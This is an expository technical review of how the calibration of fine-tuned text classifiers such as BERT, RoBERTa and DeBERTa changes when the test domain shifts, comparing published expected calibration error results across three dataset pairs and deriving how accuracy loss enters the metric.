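# Calibration of fine-tuned text classifiers when the test domain changes

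## Classifier confidence, calibration error and the paired test sets

A text classifier assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. For example, it might decide whether two questions are duplicates, or whether one sentence follows from another. Since about 2018, developers have usually built classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text and training it further on labelled examples of the task. The classifier returns a probability for every label, and users often want to rely on that probability as well as the label. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) describe a medical classifier that gives its wrong predictions low probabilities, so that doctors can find and correct them. This works only if the probabilities match how often the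 classifier is right, a property called calibration. A classifier that is calibrated on text like its training data may not be calibrated on text from other sources.

### From a sentence pair to a confidence

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa, using versions with about 110 million parameters. Much of the later work follows their experimental design. Both models are encoders, networks that take in a whole passage at once and turn it into vectors. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on more text.

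In natural language inference, one of the tasks they used, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The software first joins the two sentences into one string, with a special marker at the front and another between them. The encoder turns the string into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a small added layer, the task head, turns that vector into one raw score per label. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ labels into probabilities that sum to 1:

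$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the head together to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label over the training examples.

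In multiple-choice tasks, the candidate answers differ from item to item, so the encoder takes the context with each candidate in turn. The head produces one logit per candidate, and the softmax is computed across the candidates.

The predicted label depends only on which logit is largest, whereas the confidence depends on the distances between the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same label a confidence of 0.87. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every label, and so have the same accuracy, while their confidences differ widely. Confidence is the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, so it cannot be smaller than $1/K$, which is one third for three labels and one half for two.

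### Calibration and how to measure it

Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the correct one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be right. A finite test set seldom contains many predictions with the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins by confidence. Desai and Durrett use ten bins. He and colleagues also use ten, and specify that the first covers confidences up to 0.1, the second those above 0.1 and up to 0.2, and so on. Researchers then compute each bin's accuracy (the share of predictions that are right) and mean confidence.

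A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier has every bin on the diagonal, an overconfident one has bins below it, and an underconfident one has bins above it. A plain diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a nearly empty bin can look alarming for no good reason. In Desai and Durrett's in-domain diagrams, some low-confidence bins have an accuracy of zero because so few predictions fall there.

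Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size. With $N$ predictions in total and $|B_m|$ of them in bin $B_m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. The other forty have a confidence of 0.70, and 24 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

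Subtracting overall accuracy (78%) from mean confidence (85%) gives the signed gap, which is also 7 points in this example because both bins are overconfident. ECE and the signed gap differ when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct, ECE would still be 7 points, but accuracy would be 86% and the signed gap would be −1 point.

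A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that random guessing can achieve a calibration error of zero. On a test set with three equally common labels, a classifier that gives each label a probability of one third and picks among them at random is right a third of the time, matching its confidence. ECE therefore needs to be reported with accuracy, especially when accuracy changes from one test set to the next.

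### Three pairs of datasets

To test the effect of a change of domain, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on both held-out text from that dataset and a second dataset with the same task and labels. They did not use the second dataset's training portion. Earlier work on changes of domain had relied heavily on sentiment analysis, but Desai and Durrett chose three tasks on which accuracy drops substantially outside the training domain. He et al. later used the same splits, which makes the two papers' results easier to compare.

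| Task | Fine-tuning data (training items) | Out-of-domain data (test items) | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | SNLI, image captions (549,368) | MNLI, written and spoken English of many genres (4,907) | 3 |
| Paraphrase detection | QQP, questions from Quora (363,871) | TwitterPPDB, tweets about news stories (5,060) | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | SWAG, video and film captions (73,547) | HellaSWAG, video captions and how-to articles (5,021) | 4 |

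**SNLI to MNLI.** *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions written by crowd workers. Other workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label, which kept the labels balanced. In an invented example, the premise "A man in a red jacket walks his dog across a bridge" is paired with "A man is outdoors" (entailment), "The man is on his way to work" (neutral) and "The man is asleep at home" (contradiction).

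Captions of this sort describe a visible scene literally, so their language is narrow. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) notes that SNLI sentences are all in the present tense, a substantial limitation for work on contracts, which use many modal verbs. The Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) takes its premises from written and spoken English that varies in style, topic and formality. Another invented example pairs the premise "uh, we thought about selling last year but the kids were still in school" with the hypothesis "The speaker's children had already left school", a contradiction. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that MNLI's hypotheses were collected and validated in much the same way as SNLI's. The two datasets therefore differ greatly in vocabulary and genre but little in labelling method, which makes this pair the closest of the three to a pure change of domain. MNLI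 is also somewhat harder, because it was designed to include more challenging examples.

**QQP to TwitterPPDB.** *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (2023) describes Quora Question Pairs (QQP) as about 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, labeled by whether one rephrases the other. To give an invented example, "How can I learn guitar on my own?" and "What is the best way to teach yourself guitar?" would be a typical positive pair. TwitterPPDB instead contains short statements about the news, full of hashtags, user names and odd spellings. One tweet in the corpus reads "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger". A paraphrase of it begins "#Samsung temporarily suspended production", while a joke giving Samsung's reasoning as "if we don't build it, it won't explode" counts as a non-paraphrase.

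Desai and Durrett write that tweets in this dataset count as paraphrases if they share a link. But according to the paper that introduced the corpus, *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (Lan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017), the shared link only picked out candidate pairs. Six crowd workers then judged which of ten candidates had the same meaning as the original tweet, and the majority vote became the label. The difference matters because a shared link is weak evidence of a shared meaning. Only about a fifth of the pairs in the corpus's own test set are paraphrases. It is also unclear which labels the calibration experiments used, because the three splits in Desai and Durrett's paper add up to 56,787 pairs, over 5,000 more than the 51,524 that Lan and colleagues had labelled by hand.

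Even the human votes contain errors. An expert judged 300 of the pairs and agreed with the workers on 87% of those they had voted paraphrases. The workers had identified 79% of the pairs that the expert considered paraphrases. If a fifth of the pairs in a test set are paraphrases, these rates suggest that roughly 5 to 10 labels in every 100 would differ from the expert's. A classifier that always agreed with the expert, with confidence close to 1, would show a calibration error of 5 to 10 points that came entirely from the labels. The distortion could be much larger if the labels in the experiments rested on links alone. Part of any calibration error on TwitterPPDB may therefore come from its labels.

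**SWAG to HellaSWAG.** *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) consists of multiple-choice questions built from consecutive captions of videos and films. The classifier sees the first caption and the start of the second, and chooses among four endings. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right ending is normally taken from the real caption, while the wrong ones were written by a language model.

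The selection of those wrong endings, a procedure called adversarial filtering, is what links the two datasets. For SWAG it ran as follows:

1. A language model of an older type (an LSTM) wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each context.
2. The researchers split the data at random and trained a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the other part, they replaced generated endings that the classifier spotted easily with ones that it found harder.
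4. They repeated the second and third steps with fresh splits until the classifier did little better than chance, and crowd workers checked what was left.

SWAG's filter used fairly simple models based on stylistic features such as sentence length and word choice, and it proved too weak for BERT. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that the larger version, BERT-Large, reached 86.7% on SWAG and still reached 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Much of its success evidently came from traces of machine writing. For HellaSwag, they used a stronger generator, OpenAI's GPT, and made BERT-Large the filter. They also replaced the film captions with passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles.

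One WikiHow item recommends blaming technology for unfinished homework. BERT-Large assigned a probability of 61.5% to an incoherent ending about flying at high speed on a plane, and 29.1% to one in which the teacher has also had problems with technology. It therefore answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.615.

HellaSWAG differs from SWAG in difficulty at least as much as in domain, and the accuracies in the 2019 paper allow a rough separation of the two effects. On validation data, BERT-Large scores 86.7% when fine-tuned and tested on SWAG, but 46.7% when fine-tuned and tested on HellaSWAG. When it is fine-tuned on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, it scores 34.6%. By this estimate, harder items account for about 40 of the 52 points lost, and the change of domain accounts for the other 12. The split is approximate because the two training sets differ in size as well as content. On the WikiHow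 part of HellaSWAG, which has no counterpart in SWAG, the SWAG-trained model scores 28%, where chance is 25%.

People answer 95.6% of HellaSWAG items correctly, compared with 88% for SWAG. But HellaSWAG is hard for BERT and its contemporaries because the filter kept wrong endings that BERT classified as real. A poor calibration figure on HellaSWAG therefore reflects questions selected because a similar model got them wrong, and ordinary text from a new source may not cause the same errors.

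### Out-of-domain text and outliers

In all three pairs, every example in the new text still has a correct label among the original ones. For example, two tweets can be labeled as paraphrases or not, just as two questions can. Calibration therefore means the same thing on the new text as on the old. Confidence should match accuracy, so if accuracy falls, confidence should fall too.

An outlier, by contrast, is an input to which none of the labels applies. He and colleagues gave a classifier that they had fine-tuned on QQP passages from Wikipedia, which have nothing to do with its task, and they kept these apart from the tweets of TwitterPPDB. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and then tested it on posts about the other five. They call such inputs out-of-distribution, a term that other papers also apply to out-of-domain text.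 For these inputs they propose that the classifier should spread its probability evenly,

$$P(Y = j) = \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K,$$

which for 15 topics means a confidence of about 7%.

Giving every label equal probability is a reasonable way to express ignorance about an outlier, but it does not follow from the definition of calibration. Every prediction on an outlier is wrong, so accuracy is zero and ECE equals the mean confidence, which cannot fall below $1/K$ with $K$ labels. A two-label classifier that met Kong and colleagues' ideal would still have an ECE of 50 points on outliers. They therefore use a different test, flagging every input whose confidence falls below a threshold and scoring how well the flags identify the outliers. The uniform ideal would be a mistake on out-of-domain text. A classifier that labelled 75% of MNLI pairs correctly but reported a confidence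 of one third on each would be underconfident by about 42 points.

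## Calibration error before any correction

Developers often fine-tune a model with ordinary cross-entropy and use its softmax probabilities without correction. Many papers call such a model "out-of-the-box". On text from a new domain, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy varies with the pair of datasets, model size and pretraining method. Most of the controlled evidence comes from encoder experiments that three research groups published between 2020 and 2022.

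### Pretrained encoders and older networks

Desai and Durrett compared BERT and RoBERTa with two earlier networks, Decomposable Attention (DA), which has 382,000 parameters, and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which has 4 million. DA and ESIM match the words in one sentence of a pair against the words in the other. They start from GloVe, a fixed table with one vector per word, and learn everything else from the task's labelled examples. BERT and RoBERTa start with 110 million parameters already trained on running text.

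Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three epochs, with early stopping based on the development data. They did not tune any other settings. They ran each fine-tuning five times from different random starts and averaged the results.

| Fine-tuning → new data | Model | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain | Accuracy in-domain (%) | Accuracy out-of-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
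| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 84.63 | 57.12 |
| | ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 88.32 | 60.91 |
| | BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 90.04 | 73.52 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 91.23 | 78.79 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | DA | 3.37 | 9.79 | 85.85 | 83.36 |
| | ESIM | 3.65 | 8.38 | 87.75 | 84.00 |
| | BERT | 2.71 | 8.51 | 90.27 | 87.63 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.33 | 9.55 | 91.11 | 86.72 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 5.98 | 40.37 | 46.80 | 32.48 |
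| | ESIM | 7.01 | 19.57 | 52.09 | 32.08 |
| | BERT | 2.49 | 12.62 | 79.40 | 34.48 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.76 | 11.93 | 82.45 | 41.68 |

In-domain, BERT and RoBERTa have an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3 points on every task. The older networks, DA and ESIM, do as well or better on SNLI, where DA has the lowest error of the four, but their error is higher on SWAG. Every model's error rises out-of-domain. Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are much better calibrated there than the older networks, with up to 3.5 times lower error. That ratio comes from MNLI, where ESIM has an ECE of 12.8 points and RoBERTa 3.6. The ratio between DA and RoBERTa on HellaSWAG is similar.

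The paraphrase task doesn't support the conclusion. On TwitterPPDB, all four models have calibration errors between 8.4 and 9.8 points. ESIM has the lowest error, even though BERT and RoBERTa label about 3 more tweets in every 100 correctly.

The table also shows that a large loss of accuracy does not always come with a large increase in calibration error. RoBERTa loses 12.4 points of accuracy on MNLI, but its ECE rises by only 1.7 points, whereas on TwitterPPDB it loses 4.4 points of accuracy and its ECE rises by 7.2. BERT loses 16.5 points of accuracy on MNLI and its ECE rises by 4.5, compared with 2.6 and 5.8 on TwitterPPDB. RoBERTa's accuracy loss on HellaSWAG is about nine times its loss on TwitterPPDB, yet its ECE rises by less than one and a half times as much. Nearly unchanged accuracy on new text is therefore little evidence that a classifier's probabilities are still well calibrated.

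### Two halves of HellaSWAG

The HellaSWAG figures in the table are less reliable than they appear. Desai and Durrett split each dataset's published development set in half, using one half for development and the other for testing. The table gives results for the test halves, and their appendix gives results for the development halves. On HellaSWAG the two results are far apart, although one would expect them to be close.

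| Model | Half of HellaSWAG | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Test | 34.48 | 12.62 |
| | Development | 38.01 | 2.24 |
| RoBERTa | Test | 41.68 | 11.93 |
| | Development | 59.03 | 5.71 |

Each half has 5,021 items. If the split were random and the same models produced both sets of figures, the two accuracies would seldom differ by more than about 2 points, but RoBERTa's differ by 17. Desai and Durrett write only that they split the set in half. The split may have followed the order of the file. Zellers and colleagues found that a BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG does especially badly on the WikiHow items, so a half with most of them would be harder. The two sets of figures might also come from different fine-tuning runs, although the accuracies on SWAG itself are within a point of each other.

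BERT's ECE on the development half of HellaSWAG is slightly below its 2.51 on the development half of SWAG, even though its accuracy is 41 points lower. The widely cited rise in ECE to 12 or 13 points from SWAG to HellaSWAG therefore depends on which half of the data one uses.

ECE varies less between the development and test halves for the other two pairs. On MNLI, BERT has an ECE of 8.2 points on the development half and 7.0 on the test half, and RoBERTa has 1.4 and 3.6. On TwitterPPDB, RoBERTa has 9.6 on both halves, and BERT has 11.3 and 8.5. So a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models in these experiments may mean little. One of the paper's smaller claims is that RoBERTa always improves on BERT's in-domain calibration. This is true on the three test halves but not on the development half of SWAG, where RoBERTa's ECE is 3.0 points and BERT's is 2.5.

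### Model size

Earlier research on deep networks had found that larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. In *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Dan and Roth (2021) asked whether the same is true of pretrained encoders. They tested five BERT models that share an architecture and pretraining data but differ in depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of each layer's vectors). The smallest has 4 million parameters and the largest, BERT-base, has 110 million. They also tested ALBERT, which is as deep and wide as BERT-base but has only 12 million parameters because every layer uses the same weights.

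Their datasets include two of Desai and Durrett's pairs, SNLI to MNLI and QQP to TwitterPPDB. They also fine-tuned models directly on MNLI and TwitterPPDB, which gives the calibration error on those datasets without a domain change. The table gives uncorrected ECE, averaged over five runs. The heading "SNLI → MNLI" means fine-tuning on SNLI and testing on MNLI.

| Model (layers, width) | SNLI → SNLI | MNLI → MNLI | SNLI → MNLI | QQP → QQP | TwitterPPDB → TwitterPPDB | QQP → TwitterPPDB |
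|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2, 128) | 2.61 | 3.61 | 19.64 | 3.06 | 6.27 | 8.89 |
| BERT (4, 256) | 3.64 | 4.75 | 15.61 | 2.79 | 5.06 | 10.03 |
| BERT (4, 512) | 3.63 | 4.28 | 14.55 | 3.87 | 5.74 | 9.01 |
| BERT (8, 512) | 4.46 | 4.79 | 15.43 | 3.08 | 6.66 | 8.84 |
| ALBERT (12, 768) | 0.86 | 3.29 | 8.36 | 1.03 | 3.17 | 8.05 |
| BERT-base (12, 768) | 2.70 | 4.72 | 7.25 | 1.54 | 5.73 | 7.59 |

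In-domain, the 4-million-parameter BERT has a lower ECE than BERT-base on SNLI, MNLI, a dataset of grammaticality judgements (2.3 against 4.3 points) and a dataset of film-review sentiment (4.5 against 8.1). However, it is much less accurate. When both models are fine-tuned and tested on MNLI, it labels 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 84% for BERT-base.

When the test set changes from SNLI to MNLI, ECE rises from 2.6 to 19.6 points for the smallest BERT and from 2.7 to 7.3 for BERT-base. A developer comparing the two models on SNLI alone would have seen almost the same ECE. Their accuracy also diverges, falling to 48% for the smallest model and 70% for BERT-base. Larger models generally have lower ECE on MNLI, but there are exceptions. The eight-layer model is over 5 points more accurate than the wider of the two four-layer models, but its ECE is almost a point higher.

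ALBERT's calibration error of 8.4 points is close to BERT-base's, although ALBERT stores about a ninth as many parameters. Depth and width may therefore matter more than the number of stored parameters. This comparison is less controlled than the one within the BERT family, because ALBERT also uses a different pretraining task.

Model size affects calibration error far less on the paraphrase pair. After fine-tuning on QQP, all six models have calibration errors between 7.6 and 10.0 points on TwitterPPDB, and their accuracies are within 1.4 points of each other. In these two experiments, increasing model size substantially lowered calibration error only where it also raised accuracy.

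The results for the smaller models also qualify the case for pretraining. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the wider four-layer BERT labels 57.6% of MNLI correctly, almost the same as DA's 57.1% in the earlier experiments, but its ECE is 14.6 points, compared with 8.8 for DA. The figures come from different laboratories and possibly from different halves of the data, but those differences probably don't explain so wide a gap. Pretraining alone evidently does not ensure good calibration on a new domain. The advantage that Desai and Durrett found on MNLI applies to encoders of about 110 million parameters.

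Dan and Roth also provide a partial check on the earlier results, since both groups tested BERT-base on the same two dataset pairs. The model's out-of-domain ECE on MNLI is 7.3 points in one study and 7.0 in the other. On TwitterPPDB, it is 7.6 and 8.5 points, respectively. Dan and Roth did not test on HellaSWAG.

### How much of the rise comes from the new domain

An increase in ECE from one dataset to another reflects both the unfamiliar text and any greater difficulty of being calibrated on the second dataset. Dan and Roth's models that were fine-tuned on the second dataset help separate these two effects.

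After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT-base has an ECE of 1.5 points on QQP and 7.6 points on TwitterPPDB, a rise of about 6 points. But its ECE on TwitterPPDB is still 5.7 points when it is fine-tuned on TwitterPPDB's own training portion, which leaves only about 2 of the 6 points to attribute to the change of domain. When BERT-base is fine-tuned on SNLI, its ECE rises by 4.6 points from SNLI to MNLI, and 2.5 of these remain after the same comparison. In contrast, the smallest BERT has an ECE on MNLI of 3.6 points with MNLI training and 19.6 points with SNLI training, so the change of training data accounts for nearly all of its rise.

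These subtractions are rough because ECE isn't a neat sum of separate effects, and because the training sets differ in size as well as content. TwitterPPDB has 46,667 training pairs, while QQP has 363,871. A small training set might itself raise the calibration error.

TwitterPPDB has faulty labels, which could also keep the error high in both cases. They don't make a high error unavoidable, though, because ALBERT's ECE falls to 3.2 points when it is fine-tuned on TwitterPPDB. A model trained on noisy labels can learn to give lower probabilities where the labels conflict. Fine-tuning on QQP gives ALBERT no information about the noise in TwitterPPDB, and its ECE is then 8.1 points.

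### Pretraining method

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) compared encoders with different pretraining methods. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, each in a base version (109 to 140 million parameters) and a large version (335 to 350 million). They ran every experiment with six random seeds and chose the learning rate separately for each combination of model and dataset.

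They kept the shift from SWAG to HellaSWAG, splitting the evaluation data at random, and added a shift from IMDb film reviews to Yelp restaurant reviews. For natural language inference, they reversed the usual order, fine-tuning on MNLI and using SNLI as the new test domain. They plotted the calibration errors but did not tabulate them, so the study is more useful for ranking models than for comparing exact values.

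All five base models had a higher ECE out-of-domain than in-domain. Their order stayed broadly the same across tasks and domains, except that XLNet did better than BERT in-domain but had the largest increase in ECE of the five when the domain changed. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to the lowest, in every setting. It was also the most accurate, and it least often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

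The models' pretraining tasks may explain this. BERT learned to predict words hidden behind a special marker, XLNet learned to predict words in shuffled orders, and ELECTRA learned to detect words that a second network had replaced with plausible alternatives. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA benefits because it never sees artificial markers and learns from every word of the input. They also suggest that predicting words in shuffled order leaves XLNet vulnerable to a change of domain.

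They offer both explanations as conjectures, which they couldn't test because they lacked the computing power to pretrain models that differed only in the pretraining task. They also suggest that a larger pretraining corpus may improve calibration, since the four newer models were all better calibrated than BERT in-domain and BERT had the smallest corpus, at 16 gigabytes against 85 to 161. But corpus size can't explain XLNet's fragility, because XLNet and ELECTRA have the same corpus size and number of parameters by their figures. The difference between the two must come from the pretraining task, the architecture or some other detail of training.

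The large versions continue the trend that Dan and Roth found among smaller BERTs. They had a lower ECE than the base versions out-of-domain. Their in-domain ECE tended to be slightly higher, except in commonsense reasoning, where it was clearly lower. Xiao and colleagues recommend the large version of an encoder if the computing budget allows, because it also makes fewer errors in both settings.

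They also found that models with a lower ECE out-of-domain tended to be more accurate there. When comparing several encoders on the same new text, it is therefore reasonable to expect the more accurate one to be better calibrated. But for a single encoder, the size of the accuracy drop on a new dataset is a poor guide to how much its calibration has worsened. RoBERTa's ECE rose most steeply relative to its accuracy loss on the dataset where that loss was smallest.

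### Captions to mixed genres, and the reverse

A classifier fine-tuned on MNLI has been trained on many genres, and SNLI's captions are narrower and generally easier. Moving from MNLI to SNLI should therefore do less damage than moving from SNLI to MNLI. The accuracies are consistent with this, as Xiao and colleagues remark that their models also predicted well on SNLI.

In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) fine-tuned the base version of DeBERTa-v3, a successor to DeBERTa, on MNLI five times. Before correction, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.4 points on MNLI and 9.8 on SNLI, with standard deviations of about 0.6 across runs.

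| Direction | Model | Study | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT-base | Dan and Roth | 2.70 | 7.25 | 4.55 |
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT-base | Desai and Durrett | 2.54 | 7.03 | 4.49 |
| SNLI → MNLI | RoBERTa-base | Desai and Durrett | 1.93 | 3.62 | 1.69 |
| MNLI → SNLI | DeBERTa-v3-base | Hashimoto and colleagues | 8.36 | 9.77 | 1.41 |

The rise is small in the reverse direction, but so is RoBERTa's in the forward direction. DeBERTa-v3 has the highest error of the four on the new data mainly because its error was already high on MNLI. The two directions were tested by different laboratories with different models and training settings, so the table cannot show that one direction is safer for calibration. A small rise also does not mean that the change of domain was harmless. BERT-base is better calibrated on SNLI than on MNLI when it is trained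 on each, so DeBERTa-v3's error might have been expected to fall on SNLI, but it rose.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) provides a cleaner test, though for a different task, by testing the same models on the corpus they were fine-tuned on and on another one. The task is telling machine-written text from human writing, and the corpora are HC3 and ELI5. The paper reports the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. RoBERTa scores about 0.03 when fine-tuned and tested on the same corpus. Its score rises to 0.19 when it is fine-tuned on HC3 and tested on ELI5, but only to 0.09 in the other direction. Accuracy falls by 17 points in the first case and by 6 in the second.

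Most of the added error in the worse direction comes from human-written texts. On a scale where 1 means certainly machine-written, RoBERTa's average score for human texts rises from 0.06 on HC3 to 0.41 on ELI5, while its average for machine texts stays near 1. BERT differs much less between the two directions in the same experiment, with Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.14 on the unfamiliar corpora. How much the direction matters can thus depend on the encoder, and a result for one direction does not carry over to the other.

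### Newer encoders

DeBERTa-v3 has a calibration error of 8.4 points on MNLI, well above the 4.7 points that Dan and Roth found for BERT-base on the same dataset. This suggests that calibration does not necessarily improve with each generation of models. DeBERTa-v3 uses ELECTRA's pretraining task, the detection of replaced words, so its error also casts some doubt on the idea that this task is enough to produce good calibration. Differences in fine-tuning could account for part of the gap.

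Hashimoto and colleagues tested mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual version, on two further tasks, with very different results. When the test domain changed from IMDb film reviews to Yelp restaurant reviews, the model's ECE rose from 4.4 to 4.7 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The other task was named entity recognition, in which the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in running text. The researchers multiplied the confidences of the tokens in a name to get one confidence for the whole name. After fine-tuning on broadcast news, the ECE was 7.8 points on broadcast news, 17.1 on newswire text and 21.2 on telephone conversations.

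In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled test sets to change only the label frequencies, as when complaints go from one in ten customer messages to four in ten. They compared a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed options without training on the task. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, the increase in ECE differed between the two models by at most one point on each of five datasets. The texts within each class stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how unfamiliar language affects calibration.

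The evidence for ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, is indirect. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), a ModernBERT-base model fine-tuned to choose among listed options has an ECE of 8.0 points on the tasks it saw in training. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tests encoders' knowledge of facts without fine-tuning them for classification. In that test, ModernBERT's confidence is about as well calibrated as that of BERT and RoBERTa, or better, depending on how one computes it, but this may not hold after fine-tuning.

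Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, comes closest to testing calibration under shift. He fine-tuned six encoders from the ModernBERT line, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and found them overconfident on 145 tasks whose source datasets were absent from the training data. An unseen task changes the question and the available answers as well as the text, so this shift is wider than in any of the dataset pairs above. Stekel also cites an independent reproduction that found Laya, another model based on ModernBERT, to be underconfident, so overconfidence isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

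## How a fall in accuracy enters calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy, so it can rise when either one changes. Accuracy usually falls on text from a new domain. ECE will then change even if the classifier's confidences stay the same, and the size of the change follows from the definition of ECE.

### The signed gap as a lower bound

Let $C$ be the mean confidence on a test set and $A$ the accuracy, so that the signed gap is $C - A$. If each bin counts in proportion to its size, the bins' mean confidences average to $C$ and their accuracies average to $A$. Hence

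$$C - A = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|C - A| \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

ECE is therefore at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap. The two are equal when the gaps in all bins have the same sign, because none of them cancel in the sum. *TCE* (2023) describes a simple case in which almost all predictions fall into one bin, so ECE amounts to comparing average confidence with overall accuracy.

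The first worked example had 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 85%, an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 7 points. Suppose the same classifier makes 100 predictions on text from a new domain, again 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.70. This time only 42 of the 60 and 14 of the 40 are right, so the bin accuracies are 0.70 and 0.35:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.29.$$

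Accuracy has fallen by 22 points, to 56%, and ECE has risen by 22 points, to 29. If an overconfident classifier's confidence does not change, its ECE rises by one point for each point of accuracy it loses.

A new mistake adds the same amount to the signed gap whether the classifier's confidence in that answer is high or low. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, state the bound in a form that shows why. They compare a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers with the amount by which its confidence in its right answers falls short of 1. On the new text, the 44 wrong answers have a total confidence of 35.3, and the 56 right answers fall short of full confidence by a total of 6.3. The difference, 29 per 100 predictions, is the signed gap. When an answer with a confidence of 0.95 changes from right to wrong, the first total rises by 0.95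 and the second falls by 0.05, so the difference grows by 1. For an answer with a confidence of 0.70, the changes are 0.70 and 0.30, and the difference again grows by 1.

The sum of the two totals is an upper limit on ECE. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, this limit is 41.6 points, so ECE must be between 29 and 41.6 points for any choice of bins.

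A fall in accuracy can lower the ECE of an underconfident classifier. If its confidence is 10 points below its accuracy in every bin, a 10-point fall in accuracy in each bin reduces its ECE to zero. A classifier that label smoothing has made underconfident can therefore look well calibrated on harder text only because its accuracy has fallen.

The signed gap can be zero when ECE is large, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct an extreme case for language models that grade other models' answers. The grader reports a probability of 1/4 for half of the answers and 3/4 for the rest, but the true rates are 3/4 and 1/4 respectively. Both averages are 1/2, so the signed gap is zero even though the calibration error is 50 points. A large signed gap therefore means that a model is miscalibrated, but a model with a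 small one may still be badly calibrated. ECE has a milder form of the same weakness, since overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a single bin (*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2019).

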